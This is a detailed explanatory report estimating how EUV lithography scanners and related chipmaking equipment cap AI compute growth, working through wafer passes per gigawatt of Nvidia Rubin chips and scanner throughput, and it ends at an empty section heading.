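# How lithography machines and other chipmaking equipment limit the growth of computing power

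## From scanner to data center: how chipmaking equipment can limit computing power

Computing power for artificial intelligence (AI) comes from chips, which are made by specialised machines in factories called fabs. One of the most expensive of these machines is the lithography scanner, which projects a circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer coated with light-sensitive material. The most advanced AI chips need scanners that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres (nm, millionths of a millimetre). Only the Dutch company ASML sells them, and it builds a few dozen a year. If fabs cannot get more scanners, or more of the machines that work alongside them, they eventually cannot make more AI chips, however much customers offer to pay.

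### One wafer through the fab

A wafer is a thin disc of very pure silicon, usually 300 millimetres across, that yields a few dozen large chips or thousands of small ones. In the fab, it goes through a repeating series of steps, which Li (2023) describes for ASML's readers in *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing*.

First, a deposition machine lays a thin film over the whole wafer. Another machine coats the film with photoresist, a chemical that changes when light hits it. The wafer then enters the scanner, where light picks up the pattern of one circuit layer from a stencil called a mask (or reticle), and optics shrink the image and focus it on the photoresist. The image covers a rectangle of only 26 by 33 millimetres, so the scanner exposes one rectangle, shifts the wafer and exposes the next, dozens of times. Exposing one whole wafer for one layer is one wafer pass, the easiest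 unit for counting demand for scanners.

With the usual kind of resist, the exposed parts become soluble, and a chemical bath washes them away. An etching machine then carves the uncovered film. Works in Progress' *The world's most complex machine* (2026) describes doing this with a blast of charged chlorine or bromine gas. Depending on the layer, the fab may next fire ions into the silicon to change how it conducts, or fill the carved channels with copper or tungsten to make wires. Then it strips off the leftover resist, and the wafer is ready for another film. During this process, inspection machines look for defects and measure how well each new pattern lines up with the one beneath. The alignment error can be no more than about 3 nm, according to Dylan Patel in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, an interview from early 2026. Patel runs SemiAnalysis, a research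 firm that sells data on the chip industry, and many of the round numbers in the debate over scanners come from him.

The loop repeats because each pass makes only one flat pattern, and a chip is a stack of many. The transistors lie at the bottom. Above them come holes that connect to a first set of wires, then more holes, then wires running at right angles to the first set, and so on. According to SemiAnalysis, a chip usually has 50 to 100 patterned layers. For a chip on a 3 nm node (a node is a generation of manufacturing process, and its name no longer matches the size of anything on the chip), Patel counts about 70, of which about 20 need EUV. The EUV count depends on the version of the process. *TSMC Details 3nm Evolution* (Shilov, 2023) cites analysts' figures of up to 25 EUV layers for the first 3 nm process at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the leading AI chips, and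 up to 19 for the cheaper process that followed.

The other 50 or so layers have coarser patterns, and fabs print them with older deep ultraviolet (DUV) scanners. A wafer goes through thousands of operations, which can take more than three months in total. A new scanner therefore doesn't add to the supply of finished chips until about three months after it starts work.

### Why shorter wavelengths print finer lines

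Light spreads out when it meets an edge or a narrow gap, and longer wavelengths spread more. A mask with closely spaced parallel lines splits the light into beams that fan out, and they fan out more widely when the lines are closer together. The optics have to catch at least two neighbouring beams to reproduce the lines on the wafer, because interference between the beams forms the lines. If only one beam gets through, the resist is lit evenly and no pattern forms.

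ASML's *Rayleigh criterion equation* gives the resulting limit:

CD = k1 × λ / NA

CD is the critical dimension, the smallest feature the scanner can print. In a dense pattern it is half the distance from one line to the next. λ is the wavelength, and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics can collect. The factor k1 covers everything else about the process and cannot go below 0.25 in a single exposure, because the optics must collect two neighbouring beams. Lines a distance p apart produce neighbouring beams whose angles differ in sine by λ/p, and the optics can accept a difference of at most 2 × NA, with one beam at each edge of the cone. The smallest line spacing is therefore λ / (2 × NA), and the CD is half of that, or 0.25 × λ / NA.

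For the three kinds of scanner that matter here, the floor works out as follows:

- DUV immersion (193 nm light, NA 1.35): 0.25 × 193 / 1.35 = 35.7 nm
- Low-NA EUV, the standard machine (13.5 nm, NA 0.33): 0.25 × 13.5 / 0.33 = 10.2 nm
- High-NA EUV, the newer machine (13.5 nm, NA 0.55): 0.25 × 13.5 / 0.55 = 6.1 nm

The EUV machine can print finer features than the DUV machine because its light has a wavelength 14 times shorter, which more than makes up for its smaller numerical aperture (NA). Its NA is a quarter of the DUV machine's, which is above 1. No lens can reach an NA above 1 in air, so the DUV machine uses a film of water between its lens and the wafer.

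Real machines operate somewhat above the minimum k1. Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined* gives a resolution of 13 nm for a single exposure on a low-NA scanner, which corresponds to a k1 of about 0.32. ASML's *EUV lithography systems* gives 8 nm for High-NA, a k1 of about 0.33. Engineers lower k1 by adjusting the angle of the light and by distorting the mask so that the pattern prints correctly, and ASML's *Pushing k1 further* calls this mask distortion optical proximity correction.

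A fab can also get below the limit by exposing a layer more than once, which is called multipatterning. It prints every second line, then uses a second mask to print the lines between, which halves the spacing. Chipmakers used this method to make 22 nm features with 193 nm light. Each extra mask takes more machine time because it requires more exposure, etching and deposition. *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024) quotes ASML's own estimate that nine EUV steps on a 7 nm chip replace 34 DUV steps. Fabs can therefore run short of EUV machines even though they could go back to DUV, because doing so ties up a great deal of other equipment.

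### The chain from parts to data centers

A scanner is near the start of a long supply chain. The chain begins with subsuppliers, which make parts for the toolmakers. ASML's *2025 Annual Report* lists 5,100 suppliers, and the company reportedly makes only about 15 percent of an EUV machine itself. The mirrors come from Zeiss and the lasers from TRUMPF, both in Germany. The toolmakers are next in the chain and include, besides ASML, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan, whose machines deposit and etch material, coat wafers and inspect them.

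The toolmakers sell to the companies that run fabs. TSMC makes logic chips, the ones that do the calculating. In South Korea, SK Hynix makes memory chips and Samsung makes both kinds. Chip designers such as Nvidia and Google own no leading-edge fabs and order their chips from TSMC. TSMC also does much of the next step, advanced packaging, which joins the logic chips to stacks of fast memory. The finished modules go into data centers that Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others build, in large part for AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

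The earlier a step comes in the supply chain, the longer it takes to expand. Patel notes that Amazon has built data centers in as little as eight months, while a fab takes two to three years. He uses this difference to explain why the shortage keeps moving. Packaging was short, then power and data centers, and each shortage eased because companies could add capacity fairly quickly. Fabs could also shift production from phones and PCs to AI chips, but Nvidia is already TSMC's largest customer, and Patel thinks little production is left to shift. He expects ASML to be the limit by 2028 or 2029.

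His forecast assumes that nothing else slow to build runs out first, though memory and fab buildings obviously could. His argument about cost is harder to dispute. By his figures, a data center drawing one gigawatt costs about $50 billion, and the EUV scanners needed to make its chips in a year cost about $1.2 billion. Buyers could pay several times the present price for a scanner with little effect on the total cost. So if scanners are scarce, it must be because ASML and its suppliers can't build them fast enough.

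### Why ASML has no rival

In the mid-1990s two Japanese companies, Canon and Nikon, led the world in lithography sales. Politics was part of the reason they lost that lead. In 1997 Intel set up a consortium, EUV LLC, that paid American national laboratories to develop EUV. The US government would not let the consortium license its results to Japanese toolmakers, as VerWey recounts, but in 1999 it let ASML join in return for promises to build a factory in the United States and buy 55 percent of its parts there. In 2001 ASML bought Silicon Valley Group, the last American maker of lithography tools.

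ASML was also winning in DUV. Nikon spent the early 2000s developing a scanner that used 157 nm light, which needed lenses made of calcium fluoride, a brittle crystal that cracks under heat. ASML kept the 193 nm light and put water under the lens. By the time Nikon dropped its project in 2005, ASML had 53 percent of the market, according to Works in Progress, which gave it much more income to pay for EUV.

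In 2001, toolmakers were quoting $15 million to $20 million for an EUV machine, but ASML's first pre-production model was priced at $120 million when it shipped in 2010. Canon had given up on EUV by 2009, and VerWey says Nikon left in 2011 because of the cost. Tom's Hardware's *Nikon plans to undercut ASML on price* puts Nikon's exit in 2008, but the later date looks more likely because Nikon's 2013 annual report still mentioned its EUV work. ASML was running out of cash, and in 2012 it sold 23 percent of its shares to its three largest customers, Intel, Samsung and TSMC. The three companies also helped pay for the research. An ASML executive quoted in Hofman's *Making EUV* (2022) had once expected volume production in 2006, but the first phones with EUV-made chips went on sale in 2019.

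Nikon still competes with ASML in deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography. A newcomer to extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography would have to solve problems that took ASML two decades, and find suppliers for optics and light sources that very few companies can make.

### Shipments and the fleet

Chip production depends on the fleet, meaning all the scanners working in fabs, which is several times larger than the number ASML ships in a year. News about ASML usually covers yearly shipments, such as the 48 EUV machines Tom's Hardware gives for 2025. Hofman reports that chipmakers were using 127 of the latest EUV machines at the end of 2021, when ASML was building about 40 a year. For early 2026, Patel puts the fleet at 250 to 300 and the year's output at about 70. Scanners also stay in use for years, and his projection for 2030 still counts machines from around 2020.

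The difference matters a lot for how fast production can change. If a fleet of 275 machines gains 70 in a year, it ends the year at 345. If ASML had doubled its output to 140, the fleet would have reached 415, only a fifth more. A big increase in toolmaking therefore raises chipmaking only modestly at first and takes years to have its full effect. If deliveries stay at 70 a year, the fleet grows by 25 percent in the first year, 20 percent in the second and 17 percent in the third. ASML has to keep raising its output to hold the fleet's growth rate steady.

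The number of machines is only a rough guide to the fleet's capacity. Newer scanners expose more wafers per hour, and ASML sells upgrades for machines already in the field. Its 2025 Annual Report names these upgrades among the reasons for a 26 percent rise in service and upgrade sales. In 2022, ASML told investors that EUV capacity would grow fivefold compared with 2020, a figure calculated by multiplying the number of machines by their productivity, as SemiAnalysis' *ASML & The Semiconductor Market In 2025 & 2030* explains. Deliveries also precede usable capacity, because ASML takes each machine apart for transport and customers wait many months while engineers rebuild and test it. A scanner that ships late in one year therefore starts production in the next.

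### How fast could production grow?

In October 2026, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said that the company's planned supply for both 2027 and 2028 would not fully meet demand, and that some customers wanted to place orders for 2029 and even 2030 (Xinhua, 2026, *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028*). At the time, ASML planned to increase capacity by 30 percent in 2027 and possibly by another 30 percent in 2028 (Gore-Langton, 2026, *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans*).

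Those plans are based on what customers expect to need. Demand could rise much further in a takeoff, a period in which AI speeds up its own improvement and more computing power becomes worth almost any price. If demand for chips were almost unlimited, how fast could the supply of equipment let production grow?

For EUV scanners, one formula gives the ceiling:

**Gigawatts of AI chips per year = fleet × passes per scanner per year × AI's share of passes ÷ passes per gigawatt**

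A gigawatt of AI chips is the number of chips that fills a data center drawing one gigawatt. Patel estimates that making that many takes about 2 million scanner passes. In round numbers, 100 scanners that each make 600,000 passes a year make 60 million passes in total. If half of those passes are for AI chips, that is enough for 15 gigawatts of chips a year.

Each term can change separately. The fleet grows with deliveries. Passes per scanner depend on the speed of the machine, the hours it runs and the dose, which is the amount of light each square centimetre of resist needs. AI's share rises if phones and PCs get fewer wafers, but it cannot exceed 100 percent. Passes per gigawatt depend on the design of the chips and on how much memory goes with them, since leading-edge memory also needs EUV. The result is in gigawatts of electrical power, and each new generation of chips does more computing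 per gigawatt. Computing power can therefore grow faster than the number of gigawatts, even with the same scanners.

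## Step one: how many EUV exposures a gigawatt of AI chips needs

Patel estimates that making a gigawatt of Rubin chips takes 2 million scanner passes. Rubin is Nvidia's 2026 generation of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing. If the true number were 1 million, the same scanners could make twice as many chips.

Nvidia sells Rubin mainly in racks. Each rack has 72 GPUs and 36 Vera central processors (CPUs), according to Nvidia. It also holds 20.7 terabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and 54 terabytes of ordinary memory for the CPUs. Both kinds are DRAM, a computer's working memory, but HBM is stacked in layers and placed right beside the GPU so that data can move quickly between the two.

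### Patel's count

By Patel's figures, a gigawatt of these systems takes 55,000 wafers at 3 nm, 6,000 at 5 nm and 170,000 of DRAM. At 20 EUV layers each, the 3 nm wafers need 1.1 million EUV passes, and the 5 nm and DRAM wafers bring the total to about 2 million. Patel doesn't give separate figures for 5 nm and DRAM, but they can be estimated from the number of EUV layers at 5 nm. In *Terafab*, former ASML engineer fernandovd puts that number at about 15 for TSMC's 4NP, a process in the 5 nm family. The 5 nm wafers then need about 90,000 passes, which leaves about 810,000 for DRAM.

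| Wafers | Number per gigawatt | EUV layers | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 nm logic | 55,000 | 20 | 1,100,000 |
| 5 nm logic | 6,000 | about 15 | 90,000 |
| DRAM | 170,000 | about 4.8 (implied) | 810,000 |
| Total | 231,000 | | 2,000,000 |

Patel's total implies about five EUV layers per DRAM wafer. Since "about 2 million" is a round number, anything from four to five and a half would fit.

The figure of 20 layers for 3 nm looks right for Rubin, which uses N3P, a later version of TSMC's process. The first version had up to 25 layers, but *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) explains that 3 nm was adopted more widely only with a relaxed process that has far fewer.

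### Does a DRAM wafer really get five EUV layers?

The number of EUV exposures a DRAM wafer needs depends on who makes it. DRAM makers name their recent nodes 1a, 1b and 1c, from older to newer (Micron, the American maker, uses Greek letters). According to *Fab Tracker April 2026* (2026), Samsung and SK Hynix were making most of their DRAM on 1b that spring and starting to ramp up 1c, and Micron was at the same stage with its equivalent nodes.

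SK Hynix used EUV for one layer of its 1a DRAM and four layers of its 1b DRAM, according to TweakTown's *SK hynix ramps 1c DRAM to 6 EUV layers*. Chen (2026) gives five layers for 1c in *Estimating EUV Production Wafer Throughput in 2026*. The research firm TrendForce cites a Korean report that 1c made up 13 percent of SK Hynix's DRAM output in the second quarter of 2026 and would reach 34 percent by the fourth. The company's average DRAM wafer therefore gets a little over four EUV layers.

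Samsung uses more EUV layers. Chen, in *Samsung enlarges 1c DRAM die size, yields stuck at 60%*, cites an estimate of six or seven for its 1c node, which TrendForce says Samsung plans to use for HBM4, the HBM generation used with Rubin. Lee (2025), a Korean reporter, found that Micron's 1-gamma node, the counterpart of 1c, had EUV on only one layer.

Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin*, think Micron has effectively no chance of supplying HBM4 for Rubin. If SK Hynix supplied two thirds of the wafers and Samsung one third, the average would be almost exactly five. Micron could still supply some of the ordinary memory for the CPUs, which would lower the average to perhaps four and a half. Patel's implied figure is therefore about right for 2026, and if anything slightly high.

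### Counting the 3 nm wafers from the chips up

The figure of 55,000 wafers is harder to confirm. One way to check it is to divide a gigawatt by the power each GPU needs, then add up the silicon in that many GPUs.

The server maker Supermicro sells Rubin in blocks of 1,152 GPUs for a 5-megawatt power supply, according to its *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*. That is 4.3 kilowatts per GPU. The GPU itself draws 1.8 to 2.3 kilowatts, and the rest goes to CPUs, networking, storage and cooling. A gigawatt therefore runs about 230,000 GPUs.

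Each GPU package contains two compute dies (a die is one piece of silicon cut from the wafer), both about as large as a scanner can expose in one shot. There is also half a CPU per GPU, and the CPU's main die has the same maximum size. Switch chips carry data between the GPUs, and Chu and colleagues count 36 of them per rack, or half a chip per GPU. Each switch chip is a single die with the same size limit. Each GPU therefore needs at most three full-size dies, plus some smaller ones.

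fernandovd fits 69 dies of about 800 square millimetres on a wafer and assumes that 70 percent of them work. His figures are for Blackwell, Nvidia's previous generation, but Rubin's dies are about the same size. That gives 48 good dies, enough for 16 GPUs with their share of CPUs and switches:

**230,000 GPUs ÷ 16 GPUs per wafer ≈ 14,000 wafers**

Patel's figure is almost four times as high. Several things could explain part of the gap:

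- **Power.** Patel may count only the power that the racks draw, without cooling and other overhead. Chu and colleagues put a Rubin rack at 180 to 220 kilowatts, depending on the power setting. On that basis a gigawatt runs 330,000 to 400,000 GPUs, and the wafer count rises to between 20,000 and 25,000.
- **Other silicon.** Chiam and colleagues note that the large switches that connect racks, and the signal processors in optical cables, are also moving to 3 nm. The GPU and CPU packages have small dies for input and output as well. If all this came to a fourth full-size die per GPU, the count could reach 33,000.
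- **Yield.** Epoch AI's *Methodology*, from a research group that tracks AI trends, gives typical yields of 50 to 85 percent on advanced nodes, and large dies do worst. It also counts the good dies that are lost when packaging fails. With a 50 percent yield, the count would be 46,000.

Even with every assumption stretched in Patel's favour, then, the result is 16 percent below his.

Patel's figure of 55,000 wafers per gigawatt fits another estimate from his own firm, SemiAnalysis. Chiam and colleagues, who also write for the firm, calculate that moving a quarter of 437,000 smartphone wafers to AI would produce about 700,000 more Rubin GPUs, or 6.4 per wafer. At this rate, 55,000 wafers would make about 350,000 GPUs. These would use a gigawatt if each rack drew 205 kilowatts, which is in the middle of the published range. This strongly suggests that by a gigawatt, Patel means power at the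 racks. But because both estimates come from SemiAnalysis, the match isn't independent support for the wafer count. Also, 6.4 GPUs per wafer is only 40 percent of the number implied by the chip specifications. SemiAnalysis may be assuming poor early yields, or much more networking silicon than the specification of a single rack indicates.

The DRAM count doesn't look inflated in the same way. Each Rubin GPU has 288 gigabytes of HBM, and its half share of a CPU comes with up to 768 gigabytes of ordinary memory. HBM4 takes nearly four times as much wafer per bit as ordinary DRAM, according to Chiam and colleagues, so the HBM uses as much silicon as 1,150 gigabytes of ordinary memory. For 170,000 wafers to supply 230,000 GPUs, each wafer must produce the equivalent of about 1,300 working 16-gigabit chips, which is plausible. Supplying 350,000 GPUs would take nearly 2,000 chips per wafer, or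 one for every 36 square millimetres or so with no allowance for rejects, which is probably too tight. Patel may have assumed less CPU memory, or his DRAM count may be low.

If there were 14,000 wafers at 3 nm and the other two rows stayed the same, the total would fall from 2 million passes to about 1.2 million. Memory would then account for two thirds of the passes, and Patel's figure of three and a half scanners per gigawatt would drop to about two.

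fernandovd's own total is lower still. For Blackwell he arrives at roughly 700 million passes per terawatt, or 700,000 per gigawatt, of which 420,000 are for the GPU dies. That leaves only 280,000 for CPUs, networking and all the HBM, which is too little. His gigawatt contains 600,000 GPUs, and at 192 gigabytes each they carry slightly more HBM than 350,000 Rubin GPUs do. On Patel's numbers, the HBM alone would need nearly 500,000 passes.

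A fair range for a gigawatt of Rubin is therefore 1.2 to 2 million passes. Most of the uncertainty comes from the logic wafers. Patel's widely repeated number is at the top of the range.

### What would raise or lower the number

The table below changes one assumption at a time and keeps the rest of Patel's count. He doesn't give a yield, so the rows on yield and die size start from an assumed 70 percent.

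| Change | Passes per gigawatt |
|---|---|
| Patel's count | 2.0 million |
| Logic yield of 50 percent | 2.4 million |
| Logic yield of 85 percent | 1.8 million |
| Each large logic die split into two | 1.8 million |
| 25 EUV layers on the main logic wafers | 2.3 million |
| Twice as much HBM per gigawatt | 2.5 million |
| One EUV layer per DRAM wafer | 1.4 million |
| Six or seven EUV layers per DRAM wafer | 2.3 million |
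| Ten EUV layers per DRAM wafer | 2.9 million |

**Yield falls as die size grows**, because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. If defects fall at random, the share of good dies is e^(−D × A), where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the area of the die in square centimetres. A 70 percent yield at 800 square millimetres means about 0.045 defects per square centimetre. A die half that size would then yield 84 percent, so the same area of working silicon would take 16 percent fewer wafers. Designers can also raise yield by building in spares. The Vera CPU, for example, has 91 cores on the die but needs only 88 to work.

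**Newer logic nodes** will probably need more EUV exposures. On ASML's July 2026 earnings call, transcribed in Statementdog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), Fouquet said that investment in 3 nm, 2 nm and 1.4 nm was increasing the amount of lithography per wafer. fernandovd guesses 20 to 25 EUV layers for Intel's 14A, a 1.4 nm-class process. Going from 20 layers to 25 adds only 14 percent to the total for a gigawatt, because memory accounts for so many of the passes.

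**Memory per chip** could matter more. Chiam and colleagues expect Rubin Ultra, the next version, to carry about four times as much HBM per package. It will have four compute dies instead of two. If its power also doubles, HBM per gigawatt will double, which adds about half a million passes.

**EUV in DRAM** has the widest range. Fouquet said on the same call that DRAM makers were increasingly replacing multipatterning with single EUV exposures because single exposures were cheaper. Chen estimates that only about ten DRAM layers are too fine for a single DUV exposure, which limits how many layers would switch. Each layer that moves to EUV adds 170,000 passes per gigawatt.

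DRAM makers can also use fewer EUV layers. Samsung had planned eight or nine for 1c before it cut back, and Lee quotes a company official who spoke of internal regret over its "unreasonable introduction of EUV in DRAM". SK Hynix had waited longer to adopt EUV, and its yields and profit margins improved. Micron's single layer shows that a DRAM maker can reach a comparable node with very little EUV if it has enough DUV scanners and etching machines. If EUV passes became scarce enough, fabs could save the most passes in memory without making fewer chips.

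### From gigawatts to computing

The chips' specifications show how much more computing a gigawatt provides from one generation to the next. Chu and colleagues give 10 petaflops for a Blackwell GPU and 35 for a Rubin GPU. A petaflop is a million billion operations per second, in this case on 4-bit numbers, the coarsest format that these chips support. Dividing by the power of a full rack gives the computing per watt:

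- Blackwell: 72 × 10 petaflops ÷ 120 kilowatts = 6.0 trillion operations per second per watt
- Rubin: 72 × 35 petaflops ÷ 220 kilowatts = 11.5 trillion operations per second per watt

A gigawatt of Rubin therefore does 1.9 times as much 4-bit computing as a gigawatt of Blackwell but about 13 percent less 16-bit computing, so any conversion between gigawatts and computing has to specify the number format. In the 16-bit format, which is more precise, Rubin is only 1.6 times as fast as Blackwell, but its rack uses 1.8 times the power.

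It also has to say which power it means. In Supermicro's blocks, racks running at 220 kilowatts use about 70 percent of the supply. The conversion is then:

**Operations per second = gigawatts × 10⁹ × share of power that reaches the racks × operations per second per watt**

A data center supplied with one gigawatt could therefore perform 0.7 × 11.5 × 10²¹, or about 8 × 10²¹, 4-bit operations per second with Rubin. With the same overhead, Blackwell would perform 4.2 × 10²¹. These are peak rates, and real workloads achieve less.

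Peak rates can also understate progress. Patel estimates that Blackwell outperforms Hopper, the previous generation, by around 20 times when running large language models at 100 tokens (word fragments) per second. Their peak rates differ by only two or three times, and both use the same process node. He attributes much of the gain to faster connections between the chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* describes a similar pattern across the industry, where the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6 times. To add up different chips, Epoch AI often counts them in "H100-equivalents", the number of Nvidia's older H100 chips that would do the same computing.

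When scanners are the limit, the most useful measure is computing per EUV pass. Rubin's two compute dies take up about as much wafer as Blackwell's and do 3.5 times as much 4-bit computing, but each wafer needs about 20 EUV passes instead of 15. At equal yield, Rubin's GPU dies therefore provide 2.6 times as much computing per pass as those of Blackwell, the previous generation. Rubin also draws more power from the same area of silicon, so a gigawatt of Rubin chips needs fewer GPU wafers. Patel's figure of 2 million passes applies only to Rubin, and using it to forecast 2030 means assuming that later chips will need the same amount of silicon per watt.

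## Step two: how many wafers one scanner can expose in a year

The number of scanners needed for a gigawatt of chips depends on how many passes each scanner makes in a year:

**Passes per year = wafers per hour × availability × 8,760 hours**

Patel uses 75 wafers per hour and 90 percent availability, meaning the scanner is in working order for 90 percent of the year's 8,760 hours. That gives about 590,000 passes a year. At his 2 million passes per gigawatt, making a gigawatt of chips each year takes 3.4 scanners, which he rounds up to three and a half.

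ASML specifies that its current low-NA model, the NXE:3800E, can expose 230 wafers per hour. At the same availability, one scanner would make 1.8 million passes a year, so each gigawatt would require 1.1 scanners. The threefold gap between this result and the previous one is the largest uncertainty in the estimate.

Availability explains almost none of the gap, which must therefore come from the number of wafers exposed per hour. In 2019 the average EUV scanner was up only about 75 percent of the time, according to AnandTech's *EUV Wafers Processed and TwinScan Machine Uptime*, partly because ASML kept stopping the machines to update them. By the time the 3800E was in development, SemiWiki put availability at just under 90 percent for the fleet and 93 percent for the newest model. DUV scanners are up about 95 percent of the time, so EUV scanners have little availability left to gain.

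### How dose sets the speed

ASML specifies the speed of the 3800E at a dose of 30 millijoules per square centimetre (mJ/cm²), as ASML's *TWINSCAN NXE:3800E* notes. If a layer needs more light, the scanner has to expose each part of the wafer for longer. The time per wafer is:

**Time per wafer = overhead + number of fields × dose × field area ÷ power reaching the wafer**

Each field (one 26 by 33 millimetre exposure) covers 8.58 square centimetres. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXE:3400B* specifies a test condition of 96 fields per wafer. The overhead is the time the machine spends swapping wafers, aligning them and moving from one field to the next.

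ASML doesn't publish the overhead, but it can be calculated for an older model from two published speeds. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXE:3400C* lists 170 wafers per hour at 20 mJ/cm² and 135 at 30 mJ/cm². That is 21.2 and 26.7 seconds per wafer, so the extra 10 mJ/cm² adds 5.5 seconds. A full 30 mJ/cm² must then take 16.5 seconds, which leaves 10.2 seconds of overhead. At that dose, each field gets 0.17 seconds of light, and 1.5 watts reach the wafer. The source produces about 250 watts, so more than 99 percent of the light is lost on the way, mostly in the mirrors.

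Maas, Lercel and colleagues (2023), in *EUV Industrialization*, a set of slides from ASML, give rough source powers for the later models: 350 watts for the 3600D and over 500 for the 3800E. If the same fraction of the light reaches the wafer in each model, the formula predicts how they slow down at higher doses:

| Model | Source power | Overhead per wafer | Wafers per hour at 30 mJ/cm² (specified) | At 60 mJ/cm² | At 90 mJ/cm² |
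|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3400C | 250 W | 10.2 s | 135 | 83 | 60 |
| 3600D | 350 W | 10.7 s | 160 | 105 | 78 |
| 3800E | 500 W | 7.4 s | 230 | 151 | 112 |

The overheads look believable. The first two are nearly equal, and the third is lower because the 3800E has faster wafer stages (the tables that carry the wafer) and a new wafer handler. The exact source power doesn't matter much. At 600 watts, a figure also cited for the current source, the 3800E would expose 160 wafers per hour at 60 mJ/cm² instead of 151.

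### Why real layers need more light

An EUV photon carries 14 times as much energy as a photon of 193 nm light, so the same dose contains one-fourteenth as many photons. At 30 mJ/cm², about 20 photons land on each square nanometre. The number varies randomly by roughly the square root of the average, so a patch of 2 by 2 nm receives 82 photons, give or take 9, or 11 percent. Doubling the dose cuts this variation to 8 percent.

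This randomness makes the edges of lines ragged. Sometimes it leaves a hole closed or joins two wires that should be separate, which can ruin the chip. A fab that lowers the dose can expose more wafers on each scanner, but it could lose that gain to defective chips.

Chipmakers don't generally publish the dose for each layer, so we have to guess the average. One hint is that ASML specifies its High-NA scanner at 50 mJ/cm², according to Tom's Hardware. At that dose the 3800E would expose about 170 wafers per hour. Slowing it to 75 would require almost 150 mJ/cm², five times the dose in the 3800E's own specification. Some layers may need doses well above 60, but an average of 150 is hard to believe, so dose is probably only part of the explanation.

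### What scanners have done in fabs

The rest of the explanation is how fabs use the machines. Maas and colleagues report that in February 2022 a 3600D became the first scanner to expose more than 3,000 wafers in a day. That June, one set a weekly record by averaging more than 2,900 a day. That is about 121 wafers an hour around the clock, or about three quarters of the specified 160.

Most scanners exposed far fewer wafers. In 2022, 51 machines exposed more than half a million each, up from 15 the year before and one in 2020. During 2022, the cumulative number of wafers exposed by all EUV scanners rose from 59 million to 111 million, while the number of scanners ASML had shipped rose from 127 to 181. That is 52 million wafers for an average of 154 machines, or about 340,000 each. This average understates the output of a working scanner because it includes machines that engineers were still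 installing. Dividing by the number shipped six months earlier, about 126, gives 410,000.

These averages come to 39 to 47 wafers per hour around the clock. The 3400C, a model from the middle of that fleet, had a specified speed of 135 wafers per hour, so the average scanner ran at roughly a third of its specified speed. High doses and breakdowns account for some of the shortfall. Scanners also sit idle when other machines in the fab aren't supplying them with wafers, and they spend time on test wafers. Some are used for research or for a new process that isn't yet in full production.

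If a 3800E also ran at 29 to 35 percent of its specification, it would make 580,000 to 700,000 passes a year. Patel's 590,000 is in this range, so his figure corresponds to a new scanner used about as well as the average scanner of 2022. If a 3800E ran all year at three quarters of its specification, the rate reached in the record week of 2022, it would make 1.5 million passes.

In a severe shortage, the true number should be higher than Patel's, because a fab that can't buy more scanners has a strong reason to keep its existing ones busy. A reasonable middle case uses an average dose of 60 mJ/cm², 90 percent availability, and another 15 percent of working time lost to tests and waiting, which gives 1 million passes a year. The dose and the 15 percent are assumptions, so the result could easily be off by a third either way.

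| Case | Passes per scanner per year | Scanners per gigawatt at 2 million passes | At 1.2 million passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel's figure | 590,000 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| 3800E, middle case | 1.0 million | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 3800E, as good as the record week of 2022 | 1.5 million | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| 3800E, specified speed and 90 percent availability | 1.8 million | 1.1 | 0.7 |

The last column uses the lower end of the range for passes per gigawatt. With both uncertainties combined, the number of scanners per gigawatt could be from 0.7 to 3.4, though the two ends are unlikely. The middle case gives 1.2 to 2. These figures apply only to the 3800E, and the fleet still contains many older machines, which are slower at any dose.

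### Faster models and the 1,000-watt source

Patel said in his interview that he was ignoring improvements in throughput to keep things simple. For a forecast that runs to 2030, this matters. The specified speed at 30 mJ/cm² rose from 135 wafers per hour in 2019 to 230 in 2026, or about 8 percent a year:

| Model | First shipped or introduced | Wafers per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 3400C | 2019 | 135 |
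| 3600D | about 2021 | 160 |
| 3800E | 2024 | 195 at first, then 220, now 230 |
| 3800F | planned for 2027 | 260 |

ASML raised the 3800F's target from 250 to 260 wafers per hour in early 2026 and plans to reach full volume in 2028, according to MarketBeat's *ASML Q1 Earnings Call Highlights* (2026). SemiWiki had earlier expected the F model around 2025.

The next big increase in scanner speed depends on the light source. Evertiq's *ASML unveils EUV light source upgrade to boost chip output* (2026) reports that in February 2026 ASML announced a source that can sustain 1,000 watts, up from 600. An ASML executive told Reuters that customers could process about 330 wafers per hour by 2030. Two months later, Fouquet said 2031 in an interview published by ASML (2026), and Tom's Hardware lists the first model with that speed for 2032 or 2033. Since the light source is still a proof of concept and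 the F model was delayed by about two years, 2031 looks like the earliest date to plan on.

According to the formula for time per wafer, raising a 3800E's source power from 500 to 1,000 watts would cut the exposure time at 30 mJ/cm² from 8.2 to 4.1 seconds. With the same overhead, the machine would expose about 310 wafers per hour, a gain of 36 percent, and would need to save only another 0.6 seconds per wafer to reach 330. At 60 mJ/cm², it would go from 151 to 230 wafers per hour, a gain of 53 percent. If the source started at 600 watts instead, the gains would be 21 percent at 30 mJ/cm² and 32 percent at 60 mJ/cm². A stronger source helps most on the layers that need the most light, so the specified speeds understate its value to a fab that uses high doses.

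After that, more power brings smaller gains because each wafer also takes 7.4 seconds of overhead. Even with unlimited light, the 3800E could expose only about 490 wafers per hour. *ASML hits 1,000 W in EUV source proof of concept* (van Gerven, 2026) gives a similar figure, 400 to 500 wafers per hour, as the speed ASML's machines should eventually reach.

### Upgrading scanners that are already in fabs

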